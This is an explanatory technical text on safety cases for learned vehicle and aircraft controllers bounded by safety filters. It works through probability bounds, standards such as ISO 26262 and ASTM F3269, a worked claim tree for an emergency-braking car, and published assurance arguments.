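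In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published a way around this problem for systems with two channels, one complex and one so simple that it may have no faults at all. They call the simple channel "possibly perfect". Instead of asking how often it fails, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. Let *q* be the probability that the complex channel fails in a randomly chosen encounter, and *r* the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

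P(both fail in an encounter) ≤ *q* · *r*.

The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect, so both channels can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it and does not change with the fog. For given values of *q* and *r*, the two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied. The product is an upper limit on the probability that both channels fail, because an imperfect channel may still work in most encounters.

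In a system with a safety filter, the nominal controller is the complex channel. If tests show that the controller fails in one encounter in 1,000, and experts put the chance that the filter is imperfect at 1%, the chance that both fail in a given encounter is at most 1 in 100,000. The 1% is a degree of belief, not the share of cars with a bad filter, because a design fault in the filter would be present in every car in the fleet.

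This argument fits filters well, because a proof and exhaustive software checks may justify a high probability that the filter is perfect, meaning that it never fails in any situation within the operational design domain. A filter whose camera misses even one obstacle in 10,000 is imperfect, so *r* is 1 and the formula yields no risk reduction for it. Engineers can therefore apply the result to the filter's logic, assuming it receives correct inputs, and must account for perception separately. They must also include in *r* the chance that the disturbance bound is too small or the failure set incomplete.

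The estimates of *q* and *r* must also not be wrong for the same reason. If one team misunderstood the road conditions, both estimates may be too low. Littlewood and Rushby handle this conservatively by setting aside a probability *C* for such a common misjudgement and assuming that the system then always fails. The limit becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) · *q* · *r*.

With *C* at one in 10,000, the limit in the example rises from 1·10⁻⁵ to 1.1·10⁻⁴. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the shared assumptions, so improving either component would hardly lower it. The limit also covers only missed interventions, so developers need a separate argument about unnecessary ones.

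### Moving the integrity requirement to the filter

Developers often add a filter to avoid certifying the learned controller to the highest level. The standards permit this under certain conditions, but the system must still meet the requirement.

In aviation, the full assurance requirement moves to the filter. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper written while they were revising the standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that developers first determine the assurance level the complex function would need. The monitor, switch and recovery function must then meet that level. For example, if a learned flight controller would need the strictest level, the components that bound it must meet that level, but the controller itself can remain unassured. Developers can then change the controller after certification with little additional work. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite earlier work on autopilots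 for small aircraft, which suggests that developers can take partial credit for assurance work already done on the complex function. Military aircraft have separate airworthiness criteria, such as those in MIL-HDBK-516C.

ISO 26262 also allows ASIL decomposition, in which developers divide a requirement between components. If two sufficiently independent components have redundant requirements that serve the same safety goal, the components can have lower ASILs than the goal. But decomposition does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures, and reviews and audits remain at the goal's original level.

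Werling and colleagues point to the stricter condition that each component must be able to meet the original requirement alone. In their braking example, three separate channels based on radar, camera and a laser scanner vote on whether to brake, and two votes are enough. Each channel occasionally misses an obstacle, so none can meet the requirement alone, and all three have to keep the original level. A fourth channel, which handles normal, comfortable driving, carries no safety requirement because the others can override it whenever it reacts too weakly.

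Like the comfort channel, a learned controller behind a filter usually cannot meet the safety requirement alone, or at least nobody can show that it does. Developers therefore cannot split the level between the controller and the filter, and have to assign all of it to the filter. This works only if the filter can prevent the hazard without help from the controller.

A safety filter can be relied on only if the controller cannot disable it, because in practice a component is no more dependable than the least dependable software that can stop it. For example, if both run on one processor and a programming error in the controller occasionally takes up all the computing time, the filter will then act too late, however carefully its developers built it.

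Comparing the filter's measurements with the controller's cannot replace independence, because the comparison misses errors that affect both in the same way. ISO 26262 calls this a common mode failure and gives the example of two temperature sensors that fail but whose readings still agree to within 5 °C.

TR 5469 allows the monitor to use AI, but developers then have to justify the approach by showing how independent the monitor is of the main system. Suggested measures include separate development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and types of sensor. ASTM F3269-21 requires another component, an input manager, which checks all data from unassured sources before the monitor or recovery function can use them. For example, it may compare measurements with a known model of the aircraft's motion. This can catch a sudden jump in position, but would miss an obstacle that is invisible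 in an otherwise plausible image.

### How much testing does a filter save?

Without a filter, the direct way to demonstrate a system's safety is to test it on the road. If the system completes *n* hours without a failure, and failures occur at random with a constant rate, that rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a system with a rate of 3/*n* would complete *n* hours without a failure only about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). To show that severe harm occurs at most 5·10⁻⁸ times per hour, developers would need 60 million hours without such harm, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night almost 70 years.

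Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument for road deaths in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so under the rule, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. If the software changes significantly during this time, the earlier miles no longer count in full.

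A filter lets developers divide the claim into parts. In the example, the controller may cause one critical event per 1,000 hours, and the filter may miss one in 10,000 of these events. Confirming the controller's rate takes 3,000 hours without a critical event, or about 7,800 hours with three critical events. Confirming the filter's rate takes 30,000 critical events without a miss.

If developers wait for 30,000 critical events to occur in normal driving, at one per 1,000 hours, they need 30 million hours, so the filter has hardly reduced the testing. They can save time by staging the events on a test track or in a simulator, where engineers replace the nominal controller with one that never brakes and repeatedly send the car towards an obstacle. At one run per minute, 30,000 runs take 500 hours.

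However, staged events are a poor test for shared faults. In normal driving, the controller may fail to brake because the camera missed a dark obstacle, and the filter then fails for the same reason. In the staged test, the controller fails because the engineers told it not to brake, while the camera works normally. The test can therefore show that the filter misses only one ordinary event in 10,000, but not that shared faults cause 1% of real critical events. Engineers can also stage some shared faults, for example with dark obstacles or fog, but only those they have thought of.

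BMW's approach also greatly reduces the testing needed, but relies on its three separate channels failing independently. Werling and colleagues estimate that testing their emergency braking as a whole would take about two million encounters with a partly blocked lane, without a failure. The stricter rule of three would require six million. At one encounter every 50 hours, two million would take 100 million hours. In a smaller example, they assume 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, of which the three sensors miss zero, one and two respectively. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1·10⁻⁵ of encounters. Showing this by testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many.

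Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step and analyse dependent failures separately. The whole saving depends on this assumption. If one pedestrian in 10,000 were invisible to two sensors at once, the failure probability would be ten times as high, and a test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of missing the problem. Developers therefore have to support independence mainly with evidence about the design, such as different physical principles and separate training data.

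A proof can reduce testing effort more than staged tests can, because it covers every state in the safe set at once. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing and certification, but only if one formal guarantee can replace tests of a class of similar scenarios, such as every approach to a stationary obstacle at up to 6 m/s. They think this still has to be demonstrated, and leave open whether total effort falls once developers count the work of certifying the safe set.

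The case that a filter saves testing is strongest when developers retrain the controller often. They can keep the proof and the staged tests, and each new version needs only a few thousand hours to confirm its rate of critical events. If that rate is ten times higher than before, the rate of severe harm also rises tenfold, even though the filter is unchanged. A new controller may also fail in different situations from the old one, so developers must recheck how many of its failures coincide with the filter's.

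## How is a filter argued for in a safety case?

The small safety argument earlier for the braking car had three claims and one unsupported assumption, that the sensors report every obstacle in time. Developers who want a regulator to accept the car have to support that assumption and several others that the argument left out.

In the fuller example below, the filter applies full braking when an obstacle is too close for the car's speed and holds the brakes until the car stops. It allows for weak brakes, a delay and an error in the measured distance. The operational design domain is dry paved roads in daylight, with slopes of up to 5% and speeds of up to 6 m/s.

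### The claim tree

Eight claims support the top one. Italics mark the kind of evidence for them. A proof is a mathematical derivation, a test is a measurement on the car or its software, an analysis is a calculation or a systematic study of the design, and an expert review is a judgement by qualified people. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence more finely, into seven families. One of these is data from operation, which would add to many of the tests once the car is in service.

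- Top claim: within its operational design domain, the car is acceptably safe from collisions with stationary obstacles.
  - Side claim: if claims 1 to 8 are true, the top claim is true. *Expert review.*
  - Claim 1: The failure set covers the identified hazards.
    - 1.1 The hazard analysis found the ways in which the car could hit a stationary obstacle. *Expert review; analysis of accident reports.*
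    - 1.2 Each of these collisions corresponds to states in the failure set. *Analysis.*
    - 1.3 Other safeguards cover the hazards that the failure set leaves out, such as red lights. *Expert review.*
  - Claim 2: The safe set is robustly invariant under the stated model.
    - 2.1 From every state in the safe set, full braking keeps the car out of the failure set, whatever the disturbance within the bound. *Proof.*
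    - 2.2 The theorem, as written, describes this car and this filter. *Expert review.*
  - Claim 3: The model and the disturbance bound hold throughout the operational design domain.
    - 3.1 Full braking slows the car by at least 4 m/s². *Test.*
    - 3.2 The brakes take hold within 0.04 s of the command. *Test.*
    - 3.3 The motor cannot accelerate the car by more than 5 m/s². *Analysis; test.*
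  - Claim 4: The state estimate stays within its error bound.
    - 4.1 The sensors report every stationary obstacle by the time it is 6.5 m away. *Test.*
    - 4.2 The measured distance is wrong by at most 0.5 m. *Test.*
    - 4.3 The measured speed is never below the true speed. *Test.*
  - Claim 5: The software computes the filter correctly and on time.
    - 5.1 The program carries out the filter's formula. *Proof for the source code; test for the running program.*
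    - 5.2 The brake command leaves the computer within 0.06 s of the moment when the car reaches the braking distance. *Analysis of the longest computing time; test.*
  - Claim 6: No command bypasses the filter.
    - 6.1 Only the filter can send commands to the motor and brakes. *Analysis of the wiring and network; test.*
    - 6.2 A fault in the nominal controller cannot stop or delay the filter. *Analysis; test with deliberate faults.*
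    - 6.3 The brakes engage if the filter itself fails. *Test.*
    - 6.4 The car cannot move off until the filter is running and the road ahead is clear. *Test.*
  - Claim 7: The filter's interventions create no unacceptable new hazard.
    - 7.1 Needless stops are rare enough. *Test.*
    - 7.2 Following drivers have time to react. *Analysis; test.*
    - 7.3 The filter does not stop the car where standing still is dangerous. *Analysis; expert review.*
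  - Claim 8: The car detects that it is leaving the domain and responds safely.
    - 8.1 It detects rain, darkness and similar changes before claims 3 and 4 become false. *Test.*
    - 8.2 It then comes to a safe stop even if the usual bounds no longer hold. *Analysis; test.*

Proof supports only 2 of the 22 lowest-level claims. Most of the others rest on tests, and some of those tests can never be conclusive. No test can show that the sensors report every obstacle, so engineers have to restate claim 4.1 as a limit on how often the sensors miss one. The top claim then depends on that rate.

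Even for a single obstacle, Claim 1.2 depends on what "distance" means. Suppose the filter measures the distance from the car's front bumper to the rear wheels of a parked lorry, and the lorry's lowered tail lift sticks out 1.5 m behind them at bumper height. The car then hits the tail lift while the filter still computes a distance of 1.5 m. The theorem would be correct, but its failure set would leave out this collision.

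Claim 7 can affect the choice of filter, because two filters can both satisfy claim 2 while only the one that brakes more gently satisfies claim 7. Suppose a driver follows the car at 6 m/s with a gap of 6 m, takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the filter also brakes at 5 m/s², the following driver hits the car at about 5.5 m/s. If the filter brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver stops in time, but the car needs 9 m to stop instead of 3.6 m. The filter therefore has to start braking earlier, and the sensors have to report obstacles from further away.

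Claim 8 covers the conditions in which the rest of the argument no longer applies. According to Hess and colleagues, the usual response is a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing and stopping at the roadside. The car may have to do this in rain, when it can no longer brake at 4 m/s², so engineers can't use claim 3.1 to support the manoeuvre. They need separate bounds for it, with weaker braking and probably a lower speed.

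### What the proof contributes

The theorem behind claim 2.1 concerns a filter that starts to brake when the measured distance falls to

*D*(*v*) = (*v* + 0.5)²/(2·4) + 0.1*v* + 0.025 + 0.5,

where *v* is the measured speed in metres per second. As in the earlier formula for weak brakes, a delay and a position error, the proof adds up the worst cases. It also allows for a car that is accelerating at 5 m/s² when the filter steps in. In the 0.1 s before the brakes take hold, such a car gains 0.5 m/s and covers an extra 0.025 m. At 6 m/s, the total is 6.4 m.

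This short derivation covers every combination of speed, delay, braking strength and measurement error within the bounds, including those nobody would think to test. Engineers must also write down their assumptions to construct the proof. Hess and colleagues describe the benefit as reducing the argument about run-time safety to a closed mathematical problem within explicit bounds. The proof does not cover requirements that engineers cannot express in the model.

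The formula also shows why claim 2.2 needs its own review. The earlier formula for the same errors, *v*²/(2·4) + 0.1*v* + 0.5, left out acceleration. That was correct for the nominal controller in the example, which always coasts, but a learned controller might be accelerating when the filter starts braking. At 5 m/s, a filter with the earlier formula brakes at a measured distance of 4.1 m, and an accelerating car could then hit the obstacle at 2.3 m/s. The corrected filter brakes at 4.8 m. The earlier theorem was true but did not cover every controller that engineers might put in front of the filter, so a computer could have checked its proof without finding a mistake.

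A proof of claim 2.1 gives no support to claims 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, so it has a limited effect on the whole argument. As a rough example, if reviewers have a 1% doubt about each of the eight claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 8%. Removing all doubt about claim 2 lowers this limit only to 7%.

Such calculations can show which parts of a safety argument are in doubt, but they are a poor basis for approving a system. NASA (2016) examined proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The techniques' proponents usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

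### Turning assumptions into claims

Every assumption of the theorem needs evidence that it holds for the real car, an owner responsible for keeping it true and, if possible, a check that runs while the car is driving. The table gives one possible allocation for the braking car.

| Assumption of the theorem | Claim | Evidence before service | Owner | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking slows the car by at least 4 m/s² | 3.1 | Test stops with a full load, worn tyres and the steepest permitted slope | Brake engineers, then the workshop | Brief test braking at the start of each trip |
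| The car accelerates by at most 5 m/s² | 3.3 | Greatest motor force divided by the lowest weight of the car; road tests | Motor engineers | Comparison of measured acceleration with the limit |
| The brakes take hold within 0.1 s | 3.2 and 5.2 | Timing analysis and measurements on the complete car | System architect | Time stamps on measurements and commands |
| The sensors report the obstacle in time | 4.1 | Test approaches to many kinds of obstacle | Perception team | Comparison of camera and radar |
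| The distance is wrong by at most 0.5 m | 4.2 | The same approaches, with surveyed positions | Perception team | Comparison of changes in distance with the car's speed |
| The measured speed is never too low | 4.3 | Comparison with a reference instrument | Perception team | Comparison of wheel sensors with satellite positioning |
| The brake command reaches the brakes and lasts until the car stops | 5.1, 6.1 and 6.2 | Code verification, wiring analysis and tests with deliberate faults | System architect | Measured brake pressure |
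| The car starts inside the safe set | 6.4 | Tests of the start-up sequence | Operator | Brakes stay on until the filter confirms a clear road |

The conditions in the evidence column matter as much as the figures. A 5% descent, the steepest permitted, reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², so brakes that deliver 4.3 m/s² on a level road deliver only about 3.8 m/s² there. Tests on a level track alone would appear to support claim 3.1 even though it is false.

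Some assumptions need an owner above the individual teams. The brakes account for 0.04 s of the total delay, and the sensors and software account for 0.06 s. If a new camera adds 0.02 s, the brake tests and the proof remain valid, but the brakes may engage too late. The system architect is responsible for the total delay and has to notice the change.

A run-time check helps only if the car can still act on the result. Test braking at the start of a trip can reveal worn pads but not a slippery patch around the next bend. The car also needs a safe response when a check fails, usually the manoeuvre in claim 8.2. Much of the table therefore relies on claim 8 as a fallback, so weak evidence for it matters within the domain as well as at its edges.

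*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends dividing a safety case into three linked arguments. The risk argument covers only what directly causes or prevents a hazard, such as the strength of the brakes in a car. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as that engineers had calibrated the instruments used in the brake tests. The operational argument covers what has to happen in service, such as the workshop replacing worn pads. Markers in the risk argument show where the other two attach to it, so the workshop can find the claims it is responsible for without reading the proof. The evidence for those claims, such as maintenance records, will not exist until the car is in use.

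### A template for monitors

Engineers can base such a tree on a published argument template. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, published a set of these that it produced for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory. One of them, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), covers a learned component with a safety monitor. It has separate claims for the learned component, for the guards that detect when the system may leave its permitted region, and for the recovery action that brings it back. Engineers then have to explain in a side claim why the three together keep the system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this reasoning more important than the structure of the diagram, which they call unremarkable.

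The template classifies guards by what they monitor. A behaviour guard, such as the braking car's filter, checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds. An environment guard, such as the rain detector in claim 8.1, detects conditions that the learned component cannot handle. A health guard monitors the learned component itself, for example by checking whether tiny changes to its input cause large changes in its output.

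Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a behaviour guard is not feasible if engineers cannot easily define the permitted region. A safe set defines that region, which is the main reason the template suits filters. The template also lists doubts for filter designers to answer, some of them collected in workshops with outside experts. The table matches some of these doubts to the claims about the braking car.

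| Doubt in the template | Claim affected | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The guard sometimes takes too long | 5.2 | Simplify the guard; raise an alert when it is close to missing its deadline |
| The guard is overzealous and makes the wider system unsafe | 7 | Weigh false alarms against missed dangers; simulate the wider system early in the design |
| The system leaves its permitted conditions undetected | 8.1 | Define the conditions precisely, test detection, restrict operation |
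| The guard and the learned component share a cause of failure | 4 and 6.2 | Use different input data and separate computers, or justify a stated degree of dependence |
| Tests do not cover the whole permitted region | 2.1 and 5.1 | Test more |

A filter designer can answer the last doubt better than the template suggests, because a proof of invariance covers the whole region at once. The template is less helpful on the recovery action, because its developers assumed conventional software, which engineers can check by established methods, and did not develop that part further. Filter designers have to add claim 2.1 themselves, because correct software can still carry out a manoeuvre that starts too late.

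The template's worked example also covers a learned sensor rather than a learned controller, so the claims about the learned component need rewriting. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the templates are static, that people have to adapt them by hand, and that no systematic method ensures the resulting argument is complete.

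### When part of the filter is learned

The filter's formula is simple, but the distance that it uses may come from a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images. Claim 4 then needs evidence about that network. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for the "Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems", describes how to produce it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

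1. Define the network's role in the system and the conditions of use.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network.
3. Show that the data for training and testing suit those requirements.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way of training it.
5. Verify the trained network on data that it has not seen.
6. Show that the requirements still hold when the network runs in the complete system.

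Each stage comes with a reusable argument pattern, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. If they find a weakness during verification, they return to an earlier stage, for example to collect more data.

The second stage is especially useful for filters because the theorem's condition is a distance in metres, while machine-learning engineers usually measure detection rates. Suppose the camera can see an obstacle from 20 m away and takes 20 images a second. At 6 m/s, the car moves 0.3 m between images, so the network has about 45 chances to detect the obstacle before it is 6.5 m away. Missing 5% of images is harmless if the misses are scattered but fatal if they all show the same dark obstacle. A requirement based on claim 4.1 must therefore limit the share of approaches in which the network reports the obstacle too late, and the test data must contain complete approaches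 rather than unrelated images.

AMLAS focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and finish learning before they go into service. It suits an obstacle detector well, but is less suited to a barrier function learned through reinforcement learning or a filter whose threshold an adaptive method changes during operation. Chen and colleagues also criticise how much manual work AMLAS requires and how hard the evidence is to produce.

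A complete AMLAS argument for the detector would leave most of the filter's safety case still to be written. Paterson and colleagues stress that safety claims about a learned component make sense only in the context of the surrounding system. For the braking car, the AMLAS argument supports claim 4, and the theorem determines how good the detector has to be.

### Recording doubts

People who write a safety argument usually think of objections along the way, but the finished diagram may not record them. *Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) sets out an approach that makes the search for objections part of the method, and the Adelard templates already use it. In this approach, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or an argument, and a finished case must record the defeaters its writers have responded to.

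Claim 3.1 about the brakes can illustrate two kinds of defeater. If the engineers measured grip only in July, that is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. If a driver records a full stop at only 3 m/s² on a road covered in dry leaves, that is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false.

Hawkins lists five ways to deal with such a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or monitor the system in service. To account for the leaves, the engineers could lower the assumed deceleration to 3 m/s². At 6 m/s, the filter would then brake 8.2 m from an obstacle instead of 6.4 m, and the sensors would have to report obstacles earlier. They could instead exclude leaf-covered roads from the domain, but the car would have to detect leaves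 under claim 8.1. Or the operator could have the roads swept, which adds an operational claim with a new owner. Each solution creates a requirement elsewhere, so a useful record of a defeater includes the other claims that its solution affects.

Assurance 2.0 also asks for arguments in which the lower claims, if true, make the upper claim certain. A side claim justifies each step. Bloomfield and colleagues build such arguments from five standard steps, which all occur in the braking example:

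- Decomposition divides the top claim into the eight below it.
- Concretion makes a vague term precise, for example by defining "acceptably safe" as a maximum rate of collisions.
- Calculation or proof establishes that the safe set is invariant.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Here engineers replace the real car with the model in the theorem, and the side claim that the two are close enough rests on claims 3 and 4.
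- Evidence incorporation connects brake tests to the claim that they support.

The substitution step is the easiest to overlook in a safety argument for a filter. A diagram that links "the car will not collide" directly to "mathematical proof" omits this step.

A safety case always leaves some doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that developers have to defeat or mitigate each defeater, or openly accept it as a residual risk. Assurance 2.0 sets no fixed threshold for acceptable doubt, so developers have to propose one that suits the system. Gohar and Hunter (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that the search for defeaters also lacks structure. They sorted defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories so that reviewers can work through a common list.

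The theorem's assumptions are a good starting list for reviewing a filter. For each row of the assumptions table, a reviewer can look for a situation inside the domain where the assumption is false. This would not reveal a hazard missing from the failure set, because the theorem has no assumption about unidentified hazards.

### Keeping formal evidence up to date

Developers change software more often than brakes, and a proof about last month's version says little about today's. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, connect verification tools to the safety case so that a computer can produce and replace this evidence. Their method has four steps:

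1. Engineers write each requirement in restricted English, using a template.
2. A program translates the requirement into a formal statement.
3. A model checker searches the possible behaviours of the software model for a violation, or a theorem prover derives the property.
4. Another program inserts the result into the safety case as evidence for the matching claim.

Suppose the braking car's filter has two modes, one that passes nominal commands and one that brakes. A requirement might be that the filter never leaves the braking mode before the car has stopped. If a developer changes the condition for releasing the brakes, the tools can check the new design against the same requirement. A failed check would show that part of claim 5.1 no longer has support. If the requirement changes, an engineer has to rewrite it in the restricted language, but the remaining steps can run automatically.

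Yan and colleagues applied the method to four robotic systems, including a safety monitor for an autonomous underwater vehicle. That monitor resembles the switching logic of a filter, so the method should transfer well to claims 5 and 6. But the tools verify a model of the control software, so developers still have to show that the program in the car matches the model. They also need other tools to prove invariance for the car's continuous motion.

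Automatic updates can also make the safety case look more current than it is. The computer can renew the evidence about the software within a working day, while the evidence about road grip may be two years old, yet both appear as circles in the same diagram. Dating each piece of evidence and listing the changes that would invalidate it would help reviewers notice the difference.

### Confirmation bias and hidden assumptions

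The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her main objection, as Hawkins summarises it, is confirmation bias, in which people who start from the conclusion that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. She also objects to safety cases that developers write after finishing the design, or only because someone requires a document. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other published criticisms, including a lack of guidance on good arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty.

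Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss and described a "culture of paper safety". Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. But he also concluded, in a passage Hawkins quotes, that preparing it with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. The accident therefore shows that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but it is weak evidence against safety cases in general.

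The objection about hidden assumptions is easier to check, because a reviewer can look for them in the diagram. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* observed that many existing safety cases treated context as common knowledge and left assumptions implicit, and it proposed the Goal Structuring Notation as a remedy. The notation makes assumptions visible, but it also lets developers state a difficult claim as an assumption or context without supporting it. The small argument about the braking car put the assumption about the sensors in an oval and the dry roads in a rounded box. In the full tree, these became claims 4 and 8, which are among the hardest to support. For each oval or rounded box, a reviewer can ask what would happen if its content were false. If a collision would result, the content should be a claim with its own evidence.

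Hawkins accepts much of the criticism and replies that the process needs to change more than the notation does. In his method, developers look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, and they challenge the context and assumptions as well as the claims. Doing this before the independent review lets them change the design while that is still easy. It does not remove the bias completely, because the same people write the argument and think of the first objections.

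Other replies dispute how serious the problem is. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that Leveson did not substantiate her criticism and that published data from the North Sea do not support it. In the thread *NYTimes* on a system-safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who certify civil aircraft do not suffer from the same bias if it is such a big problem. Every method of approval does rely on people who may want the system to pass, but this does not show that safety cases handle this bias well. The fall in North Sea accidents has too many possible causes to settle the matter.

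The evidence for and against safety cases is thin. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of bias credible, but reject the premise that developers only ever write safety cases at the end. They also found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety, and the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They think the useful question is whether, and when, safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards.

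It is also unclear how much the newer methods help. Chen and colleagues use Assurance 2.0 for self-driving vehicles, and they still list confirmation bias and the difficulty of handling defeaters in practice among its limitations.

In a safety case for a filter, bias can affect the choice of bounds much more than the proof, because a computer can check every step of the proof. Suppose engineers make 20 test stops, find that the weakest deceleration was 4.1 m/s², and set the bound at 4. As with the wheeled loader's error margin, values outside the tested range remain possible. Someone assigned to find the weakest possible stop within the domain would test the bound much harder, using worn tyres and a full load on the steepest permitted slope.

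## What do published safety arguments for filtered learned controllers contain?

The claim tree for the braking car is a made-up example. The most explicit published argument for a filtered learned controller concerns a neural network that flies an aircraft. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out how such a controller could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria.

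### How the filter changes what engineers must verify

The handbook assumes that engineers can check a control function directly, as they can with a simple linear controller. Rowanhill and colleagues write the usual reasoning as

*C* and *V*, therefore *P*.

*P* stands for the properties the aircraft must have, such as avoiding collisions and staying inside a permitted area. *C* and *V* are the properties that engineers have to verify for the controller and for the rest of the aircraft. For a complex neural network, nobody can yet verify *C* in full. A filter changes the reasoning to

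*C*′ and *R* and *V*′, therefore *P*,

where *R* contains the properties of the filter, and *C*′ and *V*′ should be easier to verify than *C* and *V*. For the braking car, *C* would include "the network brakes for every obstacle", while *C*′ might require only that the network cannot block the filter. Most of the work moves into *R*.

Like most standards, the handbook does not state the argument behind its criteria, which follows the first formula. Without it, a reviewer given evidence about barrier functions would have to trust that the evidence shows the aircraft is safe. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore write out the safety argument in the Goal Structuring Notation.

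### Why only two criteria needed an argument

Rowanhill and colleagues went through the criteria relevant to autonomous control in sections 14 (system safety) and 15 (computer systems) of the handbook. They kept the handbook's own method of checking each criterion except for two, where the method was insufficient or impracticable.

| Criterion | Difficulty with a neural network | What the filter argument covers |
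|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3, evaluating software to eliminate hazardous events | Nobody can check completely that the network's commands cause no hazard | Only hazards that the filter's constraints prevent |
| 15.2.3, integration methodology, including a plan to verify every function | Nobody can cover the network's control function completely | The whole criterion |

The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because a filter that keeps the aircraft away from other aircraft and inside its permitted area does not stop the network from wasting fuel until the tanks are empty. Criterion 15.2.3 fits better because a main requirement on the control function is to keep satisfying a stated set of constraints, which the filter's theory addresses.

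### The top claim and the evidence under it

The top claim is that the combined controller is safe even when the network outputs an unsafe command, provided the filter works correctly. Rowanhill and colleagues call a command functionally safe if it keeps the constraints satisfied now and for as long as the combined controller remains in control without interruption. The definition also assumes that the aircraft carries out the command correctly. The claim therefore doesn't cover a jammed control surface, or a pilot who takes over, flies towards another aircraft and hands control back.

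The support for the claim has these parts:

- Simulations of representative scenarios and edge cases support the claim directly, but cannot establish it for a complex network.
- Every command from the network passes through the filter, and the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the constraints.
  - An algorithm exists that finds such commands reliably and in time.
  - Each constraint has a valid barrier function.
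  - The filter can satisfy all the barrier functions at once.
- The specification and safety requirements eliminate faults in the implementation.

The claim that all the barrier functions can be satisfied at once is easy to overlook. Suppose an aircraft flies between its leader and the edge of the permitted area. One barrier function may require a left turn and the other a right turn. Each is valid alone, but no command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution. The argument requires a mathematical analysis of the barrier functions as a group.

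The claim that each barrier function is correct has its own long list of evidence.

| Claim about the barrier function | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The safety constraint is correct | Specification, peer review, sign-off by the responsible authority |
| The models of the aircraft's motion are good enough | Model analysis and review, more detailed simulation, checks on that simulation |
| The models of disturbances are good enough | Table of limits, review of standards and literature, expert review |
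| The models of how the aircraft follows commands are good enough | Analysis of the models |
| Control states, update rates and delays are known | Documentation |
| The derivation is correct | The derivation itself, peer and expert review |
| The aircraft follows commands closely enough | Simulation results and evidence that the simulation is valid |
| Control is correct in typical cases | Plots of representative runs |
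| Control is correct in corner cases | Corner-case analysis, review, plots |
| Control is correct in abnormal conditions | Model analysis, review of the chosen conditions, plots |

Only one of these ten claims depends mainly on a derivation. The proportion is similar for the braking car, where proof supported 2 of 22 claims. The evidence for the claim about delays seems weak, because a document gives only the delay the designers intended. On the wheeled loader, commands were meant to be 0.25 seconds apart, but one interval lasted 0.59 seconds. The full argument also requires static analyses of signal timing and an analysis of how much computation is needed, but the claim about delays should be supported by measurements on the finished aircraft.

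Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence for the whole argument, but the categories in their breakdown add up to 55, including one goal left to whoever builds the system. The largest category is proofs, equations and mathematical analysis, with 11 items. Eight items concern requirements and assumptions, eight concern the inputs to simulations, and five are simulation results. The breakdown has no separate category for flight tests.

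### What the argument leaves out

The argument concerns an abstract design with four parts: the network, the filter, a component that sets their modes, and a recorder. It doesn't cover a particular aircraft or a trained network, so the 51 items list what a developer would have to collect. Collecting them might be hard. For instance, an aircraft's engineers could find that every barrier function for their constraints restricts the aircraft too much for it to fly usefully.

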